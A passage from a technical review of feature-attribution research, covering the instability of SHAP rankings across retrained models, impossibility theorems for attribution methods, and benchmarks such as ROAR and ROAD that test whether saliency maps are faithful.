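Model class reliance is 1 to 3 for each feature. The lower end shows that the lender could drop either feature, but the last column shows that it could not drop both. The two ranges also seem to allow a single model with a reliance of 3 on each feature, but this class contains no such model. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) avoids that mistake by recording each model's reliance on every feature in one vector.

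The range depends heavily on which models the analyst includes. If w can be any number, they include 10x₁ − 9x₂, which predicts just as well and has a reliance on x₁ of 201. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures computed over a Rashomon set are themselves unstable.

Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. COMPAS is proprietary, so they couldn't inspect the model itself. They fitted flexible models to its scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion holds only if at least one of their well-fitting models relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

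### The impossibility theorem

In a May 2026 preprint, Caraker and colleagues, three independent researchers, formalize the problem of near copies as a theorem. It concerns rankings by global attribution, such as the average absolute SHAP value, and three properties a user might want them to have.

- *Faithful*: if a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
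- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that retraining might produce.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions that add up to a difference in output.

The theorem assumes that x₁ has the larger attribution in one possible model and x₂ has the larger attribution in another. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say x₁ above x₂. A stable ranking must keep that order for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put x₂ above x₁, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

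The proof is valid, but it shows only that one fixed order can't match two opposite ones. How much this matters depends on how often retraining reverses the order. If x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each order is equally likely, and two retrained models will disagree half the time.

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unequally different types of model divide credit between two interchangeable features with correlation ρ.

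| Model type | Larger attribution ÷ smaller | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1/(1 − ρ²) | The first feature chosen absorbs most of the shared signal |
| Lasso | Infinite | It keeps one feature and drops the other |
| Random forest | Approaches 1 as trees are added | Each tree trains separately |
| Neural network | No general formula | The result depends on the random starting weights |

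These bounds are less certain than the theorem. The formula for boosted trees depends on axioms about how often each feature is used for a split, and it assumes that attributions are proportional to those counts. At ρ = 0.9 it predicts a ratio of 5.3. In experiments with XGBoost, a boosting program, the ratio of split counts was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. Caraker and colleagues accept that the bounds are only order-of-magnitude predictions. They verified 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that checks proofs, but Lean can't check whether the axioms hold for real trees.

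The paper's claim about Lasso is too strong because it covers any positive correlation. If the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise and the two features have a correlation of 0.5, Lasso with a light penalty and plenty of data keeps both with nearly equal weights. It reliably drops one only when that feature adds little predictive information to the other.

A ratio near 1 between two features' attributions doesn't make their ranking stable either. A random forest may give two interchangeable features attributions of 0.101 and 0.100, and a retrained forest could easily reverse their order. The forest divides the credit more evenly, but chance still determines which feature ranks first.

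### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Two of the features, the "worst" perimeter and the "worst" area of the cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98, and their ranking order reversed in 48% of comparisons between models. Of the 435 pairs of features, 162 changed order more than 10% of the time. That number fell to 102 when all the models used the same training and test patients, so some of the variation came from the data split.

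Neural networks did worse, with 380 unstable pairs. Rerunning Kernel SHAP on one fixed network with different random samples made 47 pairs unstable, so sampling error explains only a small part of the instability.

The order of two features can change when they are both correlated and similarly important. Correlation alone isn't enough. In data from LendingClub, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age had about three times the attribution and always came first.

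The researchers also trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of its models reversed the usual order of any pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. By this test, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

The paper's introduction presents the 68% as the share of datasets in which the "most important feature" changes. The survey didn't measure that, since the unstable pair could be anywhere in the ranking.

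Caraker and colleagues call 68% a lower bound because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. They give the survey's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real instability) as 32% in one passage and about 60% in another. But the survey could also overcount, because it flags a dataset if even one pair is flagged, and flags a pair if as few as three of the 20 models reverse it. A pair that reverses in only 5% of models would be flagged about 8% of the time. If 30 such pairs varied independently, the chance of flagging at least one would be about 90%. Datasets with many features have many pairs, so overcounting may account for part of the 93%.

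### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy, DASH, leaves some pairs of features unranked. The analyst trains multiple models with different random seeds, calculates each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these values over the models. On simulated data with groups of five features correlated at 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals within groups from 19% to 4%.

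Two features' average attributions over a limited number of models are almost never exactly equal, so in practice analysts use a statistical test to decide whether the features are tied. If the difference between the two attributions has standard deviation σ from one model to the next, its average over M models has a standard error of σ/√M. The analyst divides the observed average difference by this standard error and reports a tie if the absolute value of the result is below 1.96.

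To choose M, Caraker and colleagues use the formula

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

The number 2.71 is 1.645², and a normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time. The formula therefore gives the number of models to average so that the pair is in the wrong order 5% of the time. When σ/Δ = 3, it gives 2.71 × 9 = 24.4, rounded up to 25 models. The table also lists the number needed for a 1% error rate, calculated with 5.41 in place of 2.71.

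| σ/Δ | Wrong order with one model | Models needed for 5% | Models needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 37% | 25 | 49 |
| 10 | 46% | 271 | 542 |

For a pair with σ/Δ = 3, the formula doesn't support the claim in the paper's summary that 25 or more models bring the rate of reversals below 1%. Two analysts who each average 25 models of their own would still disagree about the order of the two features 9% of the time. If they apply the test for ties, each would report a tie about 60% of the time, even though one feature is more important on average. A tie may mean only that the analyst trained too few models to detect the difference.

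The breast cancer results have a similar problem. The ranking of perimeter and area reversed 30% of the time with averages of 25 models and never with averages of 50. But the researchers had only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 used the same models and a reversal was impossible. By their formula, this pair needs about 120 models.

### Which model to explain

A changed ranking may correctly reflect a change in the model. If the lender replaces the model that returns x₁ with the one that returns x₂, payslip income should drop to the bottom of the ranking, because the new model ignores it. Averaging the attributions from the two models would still give payslip income half the credit.

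Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with five correlated income features and 25 equally plausible models. Of the 6,602 applicants the lender refused, 43% would get a different main reason depending on which model it used. This should concern regulators, because the stated reason can depend on a random seed. They raise the same concern about audits for discrimination, and suggest that refusal letters name correlated features jointly. But the lender used only one model to refuse the applicant, and American rules require it to give the actual reason, so that model's own attributions are better evidence for the letter than an average over models the lender never used.

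For a biologist looking for genes related to a disease, the average across retrained models is more useful. If retraining keeps reversing the order of two genes, the data and the training method do not clearly favour either, and a paper that names only the gene ranked higher in one run is reporting a difference caused by the random seed.

Caraker and colleagues recognise both purposes. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend using that model's SHAP values with a warning about unstable pairs. They also suggest reporting a total for each correlated group, which is often more stable than the individual attributions. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the individual attributions range from 0 to 1, but their sum is 1 for all three models.

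## What an attribution score does not imply about a model

Even if the lender settles on one model, one attribution method and one baseline, so that the attributions stop changing, people tend to draw two conclusions from them that don't follow. They take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero to mean that the model ignores the feature.

The rule about signs fails even for the lender's weighted sum. The refused applicant's income has an attribution of −3 against the average applicant only because it is below average, and a higher income would raise her score. In a linear model, dividing the attribution by the difference between her income and the average, −3 ÷ (44 − 50), gives back the weight of 0.5. This generally doesn't work for curved models.

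### A negative attribution on a rising curve

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study a family of models with one feature that includes f(x) = a·x² − x. Take the input x = 1 and a baseline with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. Since there is only one feature, any complete method must give it the whole gap between the output and the average output:

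attribution = (a − 1) − 0.6a = 0.4a − 1

slope at x = 1: 2a − 1

At x = 1, the output is 0 and the average output is 0.6, so the attribution is −0.6, which correctly indicates a below-average output. But the slope is +1, and raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11. An analyst who wants a higher output should therefore raise x slightly, even though the negative attribution might seem to be a reason to lower it.

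The two signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, that happens 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues claim an error rate of at least a quarter for the whole family, but they tacitly assume a baseline mean of 0 in their proof. With a mean of 0.7 and the same mean square, the attribution is 0.4a − 0.3, and the signs disagree only for a between 0.5 and 0.75, about 8% of the time. How often the signs disagree therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

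### Attribution as evidence in a hypothesis test

The paper's main theorem, published in PNAS in 2024, is much more general. It concerns an analyst who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by at most δ from its actual value. She tests a null hypothesis, such as "the score rises with income", against an alternative, such as "the score falls with income". She sees the attributions but can't run the model, and she may use any rule, including a randomized one, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good her rule is.

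- *Specificity*: the probability that she keeps the null hypothesis when it is true.
- *Sensitivity*: the probability that she rejects it when the alternative is true. This is the statistical term and has nothing to do with the slope of the output.

Both are worst-case figures, calculated for whichever model consistent with the hypothesis is hardest on the rule. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and guessing in general gives specificity = 1 − sensitivity. The theorem states that for any attribution method that is both complete and linear,

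specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule based on the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem therefore applies to integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but don't prove one.

The theorem requires the baseline to include some values of the feature outside the window of ±δ, which is almost always true in practice. It also requires the class of possible models to contain functions that follow either candidate answer inside the window and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second requirement.

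The theorem also requires features to take more than a few values, which excludes on/off features. It therefore does not directly cover one of the paper's own examples, in which a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise Liu and colleagues for concluding from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion is still unsafe, because a Shapley value averages a feature's effects over the different orders in which features can be added, and those effects can cancel. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two features is on, and the baseline has both off. With both on, each feature has a Shapley value of ½(1) + ½(−1) = 0, although switching off either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

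### Constructing models with any attribution

The proof relies on the distance between the baseline and the input. A complete method compares the applicant with a baseline that may be far away, but the analyst is asking about small changes to the applicant's own values. Suppose the score depends only on income, the applicant's income is 60, the baseline income is 50 and the window is ±5. The four models below all give her a score of 30.

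| Model | Change in score per unit of income, from 55 to 65 | Score at the baseline of 50 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | 25 | +5 |
| B | +0.5 | 40 | −10 |
| C | −0.5 | 25 | +5 |
| D | −0.5 | 40 | −10 |

Each model consists of a straight line from 55 to 65 and a second line from 55 down to the baseline at 50. The attribution is 30 minus the score at 50, so changing the second line can produce any attribution without changing the model between 55 and 65. Linearity extends the construction to many features by allowing a separate function to be added for each.

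Models A and C have the same attribution, so the analyst's rule must treat them alike, even though a raise increases the applicant's score under A and lowers it under C. If the rule rejects "the score rises" with probability h when the attribution is +5, its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity is at most h, so the two add up to at most 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any two behaviours an analyst might want to distinguish, there are models that differ in exactly that respect and have the same attributions. This is stronger than showing that some pairs of different models share an attribution, which they acknowledge is unsurprising because any short summary of a complicated model leaves something out.

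A gradient would distinguish A from C because it depends only on the model near the input. The researchers prove that gradients succeed when the window is small enough. But how small depends on the model, and the gradient doesn't show this, because a model can be flat at the applicant's exact income and steep just beside it.

### Tests on trained networks

Models like these might be rare among networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten small networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test examples.

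The right answers came from running each network on 20 copies of an example with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The attributions were then tested on two tasks.

- *Recourse*, meaning changes that would get a person a better decision: is the output higher on average when the feature goes up than when it goes down? The rule answered yes if the attribution exceeded a threshold.
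- *Spurious features*: does the output vary with this feature more than in 80% of a set of comparison cases? The rule answered yes if the absolute attribution exceeded a threshold.

Across 40 thresholds, SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks and no better on others. On images, all the methods performed about as well as guessing.

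The poor result for recourse may be partly due to the rule, which has the same fault as reading the sign of the applicant's income attribution. When integrated gradients uses the average as its baseline, many feature values are below the baseline, and their attributions have the opposite sign to the slope even in a linear model. No value in the data is below the baseline when it is set to each feature's minimum, and integrated gradients did generally do better with that baseline. The theorem covers every possible rule, including one that divides by the distance from the baseline, but the experiments used only one rule per task.

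The image results are also hard to interpret because the researchers tested ten random pixels per image, one at a time, while their version of SHAP for images masked groups of pixels. People who look at a heat map rarely want to know what happens if one pixel becomes slightly brighter. The tabular results are better evidence that the theorem's conclusion applies to ordinary networks, although the networks tested on tabular data were small even for 2022.

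### Running the model directly

An analyst who can run the model can test its behaviour directly instead of inferring it from attributions. If she wants to know whether changing the ten pixels where a watermark appears alters a classifier's output, she can draw random values for those pixels within the window, run the model on each draw and report an effect if any output differs from the original. When no change within the window alters the output, the test never reports an effect, so its specificity is 1.

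The sensitivity depends on how likely the random values are to hit a place where the model reacts. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output can't change by more than L per unit of change in the features. If it changes by ε at some point, then it must also have changed at least a little at every point closer than ε/L. For one feature and a window of width δ, this gives a stretch of width 2ε/L to hit, and after n runs

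sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

When p features move together, the stretch becomes a p-dimensional cube, and its share of the window is (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ. With L = 1, a window of δ = 0.05 and a change of ε = 0.01, the share is 0.4 for one feature and 0.4¹⁰, or about one ten-thousandth, for ten features. The paper estimates that reaching 90% sensitivity for ten features takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the formula gives about 22,000.

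Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes the whole cube fits inside the window. If the model reacts only near a corner, half of each side of the cube falls outside, and the share drops to 0.2ᵖ.

| Features moving together | Runs for 90% sensitivity, reaction in the middle of the window | Runs for 90% sensitivity, reaction at a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 5 | 224 | 7,200 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 22 million |
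| 20 | 209 million | 220 trillion |

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the number of runs required grows exponentially in the worst case, however the analyst chooses them. The model may respond only to one narrow combination of values, and runs that miss it don't reveal where it is.

A narrower question takes far fewer runs to answer. Varying the ten pixels one at a time takes about 110 runs, but it misses reactions that occur only when several pixels change together. If the analyst only wants to know whether erasing the watermark changes this diagnosis, one extra run is enough, provided she has decided what to put in its place. The paper's practical advice is therefore to define the task before choosing a method.

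### Recourse and robustness

A refused applicant needs to know which features to change and in which direction, and she would reasonably expect someone with almost identical records to get similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can always do both. They treat the attributions as a direction and call a method *recourse sensitive* if following that direction leads to a good enough result within the distance the person can manage. A method is *robust* if its attributions change continuously with the input. For any way of scoring results that meets mild conditions, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties. The theorem covers every attribution method, whether or not it is complete and linear.

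The function f(x) = x² shows the conflict between recourse sensitivity and continuity. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by 1 and can move x by at most 2. Below −0.75 she has to move left, and above 0.75 she has to move right. A recourse-sensitive attribution must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is also continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives her no direction even though moving either way would work. SmoothGrad, for example, gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0.

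In a second example, an automated check accepts a photograph only if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. Fokkema and colleagues applied LIME, SHAP and gradient methods to two rejected photographs, both of which would have passed with a darker background. For one photograph, the gradient methods and one version of LIME helped show how to get it accepted. For the other, every method produced a flat attribution map that was no help.

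The researchers would give up robustness before recourse, since the explanation is meant to help the person get a better decision. Their most appealing solution is to list every direction that works, such as "make the background lighter or darker", instead of choosing one. The conflict also disappears in ordinary accept-or-reject decisions if the accepted inputs form a *convex* region, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside it. The nearest accepted input is then unique and changes smoothly as the applicant's details change. The lender's weighted sum produces a convex region, but a neural network's accepted region could have almost any shape.

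Bilodeau and colleagues point out that the problem in this result arises near points where the right advice changes direction, while their own theorem applies at any input.

### Local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients, all fit a linear model to the original one. The methods differ in the neighbourhood where they fit it and in how they measure error. The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the gap between the model and the best simple approximation to it.

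For f(x) = x² − x, the line that matches the curve at x = 1 is x − 1. At 1.1 the line gives 0.1, close to the true 0.11, but at −1 it gives −2, and the true output is 2. No straight line fits a curve everywhere, so the theorem is hardly surprising, but it does mean that an explanation can be best only for a specified neighbourhood. Han and colleagues recommend choosing methods that exactly recover the original model when that model is simple enough. That is a sensible minimum requirement, though it can't show how a method will behave on a complicated model.

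### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Another criticism uses a logical definition of relevance. Some sets of feature values guarantee the output whatever the other features are, but lose that guarantee if any value is dropped. A feature is *relevant* to a decision if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions of any number of on/off features.

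An odd scoring rule shows how this can happen. Applicants with a guarantor score 50, whether or not they have collateral. Those without a guarantor score 60 with collateral and 20 without. If the four combinations are equally common, the average score is 45. An applicant with both scores 50 and would still score 50 without collateral, so her collateral is irrelevant to her score.

| Known features | Average score |
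|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| Guarantor | 50 |
| Collateral | 55 |
| Both | 50 |

Adding the guarantor first raises the score by 5 and adding it second lowers the score by 5, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding collateral first raises the score by 10 and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 5, the whole gap between the applicant's score and the average.

These values correctly divide the gap. Collateral raises the average score across applicants, and a guarantor helps some and hurts others. The values are wrong only if they are read as showing which facts were enough to settle this applicant's score. The titles of the two papers are therefore somewhat stronger than the proofs support, but the warning is fair, since a person who sees "collateral 5, guarantor 0" will probably conclude that the guarantor made no difference.

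### Models and methods outside the theorem

An obvious objection to the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is that it concerns the worst case. It requires only that the model class contain the troublesome functions, whereas the retraining theorem of Caraker and colleagues requires two models that training might actually produce. A network can represent far more functions than training is likely to find. The Bilodeau theorem also rules out only a guarantee that attributions will beat guessing. They may still do so on particular problems, and local methods sometimes did well in the experiments.

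Restricting the model can restore some of the lost inferences. Suppose the lender builds its model so that the score never falls as income rises. This rules out models C and D, and also B, whose score falls as income rises from 50 to 55. If integrated gradients then gives zero to an above-baseline income, the score must be flat in income at every point on the line from the baseline to the applicant. A positive attribution still doesn't show that another raise would help, because the score may have levelled off before reaching the applicant's income. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, limiting how steep the model can be is not enough by itself, because their construction also works with gently sloping pieces.

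In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out in more detail which restrictions help. They start with all the models that someone considers possible and that give the observed output, then keep only those that would have produced the same explanation. The explanation is *informative* if this narrowing reduces the set's ability to fit random labels, which is a standard measure of how complex a set of functions is.

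| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |

A limit on how fast the slope changes makes a gradient useful beyond a single point. If the slope is 1 at x = 1 and can change by at most 2 per unit, then the output must rise with x everywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Günther and colleagues suggest that a developer could supply such a limit with each explanation by certifying that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input. They doubt that, without this information, current local methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act.

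This definition is demanding, however. SHAP also fails it for models that add up one deep tree per feature, even though SHAP then gives exactly how far each feature's tree moved this output from its average. The explanation counts as uninformative because it reveals too little about the model's outputs for other people. That should matter more to an auditor looking for a general pattern than to an applicant who only wants to know how the lender arrived at her score.

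Other researchers have given up one or both of the properties the theorem requires. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* drops completeness as "overly restrictive" and keeps linearity. It chooses attributions for functions that are 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, then adds up these attributions to explain more complicated models.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models published in September, is neither complete nor linear. It learns a score for each component of the model and uses the scores to choose which components to keep when only a limited number can stay active. Only the differences between scores affect this choice. Adding 10 to every score changes their total but selects the same components, so the total gives no information about the change in output. Completeness would require the total to equal that change. If there is only one component, its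 score stays at its starting value of 0 because there is no other score to compare it with.

The theorem therefore does not apply to this method, but that is not evidence that the method's scores are accurate. Plain gradients are not complete either, and they did no better than guessing on the image tasks.

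## Testing attribution methods where the right answer is known

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution matches what the model computes. It is hard to measure because nobody knows the correct attributions for a trained image network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew them wouldn't need an attribution method.

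A heat map that looks right is poor evidence of what the network used. If a network diagnoses arthritis from the hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, a doctor may find an unfaithful map that highlights the knee more convincing than a faithful one that highlights the tag. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared several methods' maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps closely resembled the filter's output, even though the filter uses neither the network nor its training data.

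### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct map. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and recalculated the map after each step. If the map barely changes, it can't depend on what the network learned. In a second version, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

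Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit during the backward pass, which produces crisp outlines.

In maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the absolute scores kept much of their original ranking. But the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The image stays visible partly because black pixels get a score of zero when the baseline is black. If 600 of the 784 pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit are black, two unrelated networks both produce a map in the shape of the digit, and a viewer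 may take the shape as a sign that the network recognised it.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the task. When a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object, so similar maps do not necessarily mean the method is flawed. They built tasks where the two networks should differ. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

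Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is a set of example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. For ordinary photographs of one object, an engineer still couldn't tell a working network from a scrambled one by looking at the method's maps. They also worry that the test is too weak to separate good methods from bad, which seems right, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass easily.

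Passing the test therefore shows only that the map depends on the network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a transformer that classifies images, and wrongly takes the low similarity after scrambling as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

### Deleting the top-ranked pixels

A more demanding test deletes the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. If the attributions are faithful, accuracy should fall more than it does when random pixels are deleted. But accuracy may fall partly because deletion produces strange images.

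Hooker and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses because images with pixels removed are unfamiliar to it. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the unfamiliar images rather than from lost information.

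Their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), makes retraining part of the test.

1. Calculate attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts in the method's favour.

The researchers first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until the 12 uninformative features had been removed.

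On three large photograph collections, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. Averaging over noisy copies of each image with SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants did far better than random: one averages the squared gradients, and the other takes the variance of the gradients. The full study needed 540 altered datasets and five networks for each, or 2,700 training runs.

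A poor ROAR score doesn't prove that an attribution is wrong, however. When the lender's model uses payslip income and ignores the near-identical bank deposits, a faithful method ranks payslip income first, ROAR deletes it, and the retrained model predicts just as well from the deposits. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* points out that ROAR then gives the correct attribution a poor score. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, so they test several deletion levels. But ROAR still tests the retrained model, so it measures how much information the deleted pixels held rather than whether the original network used them.

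### When the holes give away the answer

Retraining also creates a problem, because a network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted this, and Rong, Leemann and colleagues made it their main criticism in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). Suppose a network is trained to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method highlights the object, so deletion leaves a hole where the object was. The retrained network can infer the object's side from the hole, and the method gets a bad score because accuracy stays high.

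In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (2022), the same researchers trained a network on the holes alone, with no pixel values. For one attribution method, this network classified almost 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), makes missing pixels harder to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four on the diagonals have a weight of 1/12 each. If the side neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbours are missing too, the program solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't easily recognise the filled pixels.

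The researchers ranked eight attribution methods in different ways and used rank correlation to check whether the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

| Rankings compared | Average colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the most important pixels first or the least important first, with retraining | Just below 0 | 0.59 |
| The same comparison without retraining | 0.01 | 0.54 |
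| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.05 | 0.95 |

ROAD skips retraining because it hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods once the removed pixels were filled in. This cut the time to test one method from about 100 minutes to 42 seconds. But the eight methods tested were all versions of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, and the experiment used only CIFAR-10's small photographs. The different versions of the test could also share a fault.

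In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo report one such fault. They blurred attribution maps without using the network, then ran both tests. Blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons for ROAR and 78 of 81 for ROAD, although many of the gains were small. Blurring can't add information about the network, so they conclude that a better score doesn't necessarily mean a more informative map.

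That argument alone isn't decisive, because blurring might make a noisy map more accurate, just as averaging several nearby thermometers gives a better estimate of the temperature without adding information. Their comparison of two random deletions is harder to rebut. With half of each bird photograph missing, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle, though neither deletion used the network. Scattered pixels are easy to fill in from their surroundings, whereas a rectangle can remove the whole bird. This may partly explain why single-gradient methods, whose top pixels are widely scattered, did so badly in the original ROAR study, and why the two successful variants, which tended to remove whole objects, did so well.

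ROAD is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its new method had the best overall ROAD score on ImageNet for all three classifiers it tested. It also checks whether the attributions fall on the object in the photograph, using outlines from a separate segmentation model and hand-drawn boxes. This check assumes that the classifier relies on the object, so a faithful map will score lower if the classifier recognises a boat by the water around it.

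Unfamiliar inputs cause the same difficulty with language models. When Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on Llama, for example, they measured how well each explanation described the model's behaviour on masked text, which may differ from its behaviour on text that people write.

Passing a deletion test means that removing the highlighted pixels together hurts the model's performance. The test provides little evidence about any single pixel's score. A comparison with random deletion should use deleted regions of a similar shape.

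### Planting a feature the model must use

Researchers can get closer to a known answer by altering the training data. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) pastes objects into scenes and trains one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The object should matter more to the first network than to the second, and an attribution method should reflect that difference. But this gives only a comparison, and the full correct answer is harder to find. In one earlier benchmark, every dog had one kind of background and every bird another, and its designers expected attributions to fall on the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found that a network could do well using the animal alone, the background alone or both.

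*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* describes a test in which only a known alteration to the image can predict the label. The test uses photographs of two similar bird species, with labels reassigned by coin flip so that nothing in the original photographs predicts them. Every image with a positive label is then altered by adding a watermark, blur, noise, or a shift in brightness or hue to part of it. A network that guesses has practically no chance of labelling 95% of 200 test images correctly, so any network that accurate must use the alteration.

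The researchers trained 100 networks, of which 70 passed 95%. For each, they calculated the share of total absolute attribution that fell inside the altered region. For an unaltered image, they used the region where the alteration would have been, because a network may legitimately classify an image as negative based on the absence of the alteration. The correct share is close to 100%.

None of the five methods came close consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution in a region that covered 40% of the image. Random attributions would have put 40% there. On average, a pixel inside the region therefore got about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside. The measure is strict, though. If a region covers 10% of the image and its pixels score ten times as high as the rest, it would be obvious to a viewer, but its share would be only 53%.

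Methods often detected the presence of a watermark but not its absence. Maps of negative images could therefore mislead people about why the network rejected those images. Zhou and colleagues suggest that LIME has this problem because it can hide a watermark but can't easily create one.

A similar test used beer reviews with randomly assigned labels. The researchers changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A small pre-transformer text classifier with an attention layer labelled over 97% of reviews correctly, so it must have relied on these words. They made up 7.9% of the text but received only 8.6% of the attention weight. Anyone using the weights as attributions would therefore have missed nearly all of what the classifier relied on.

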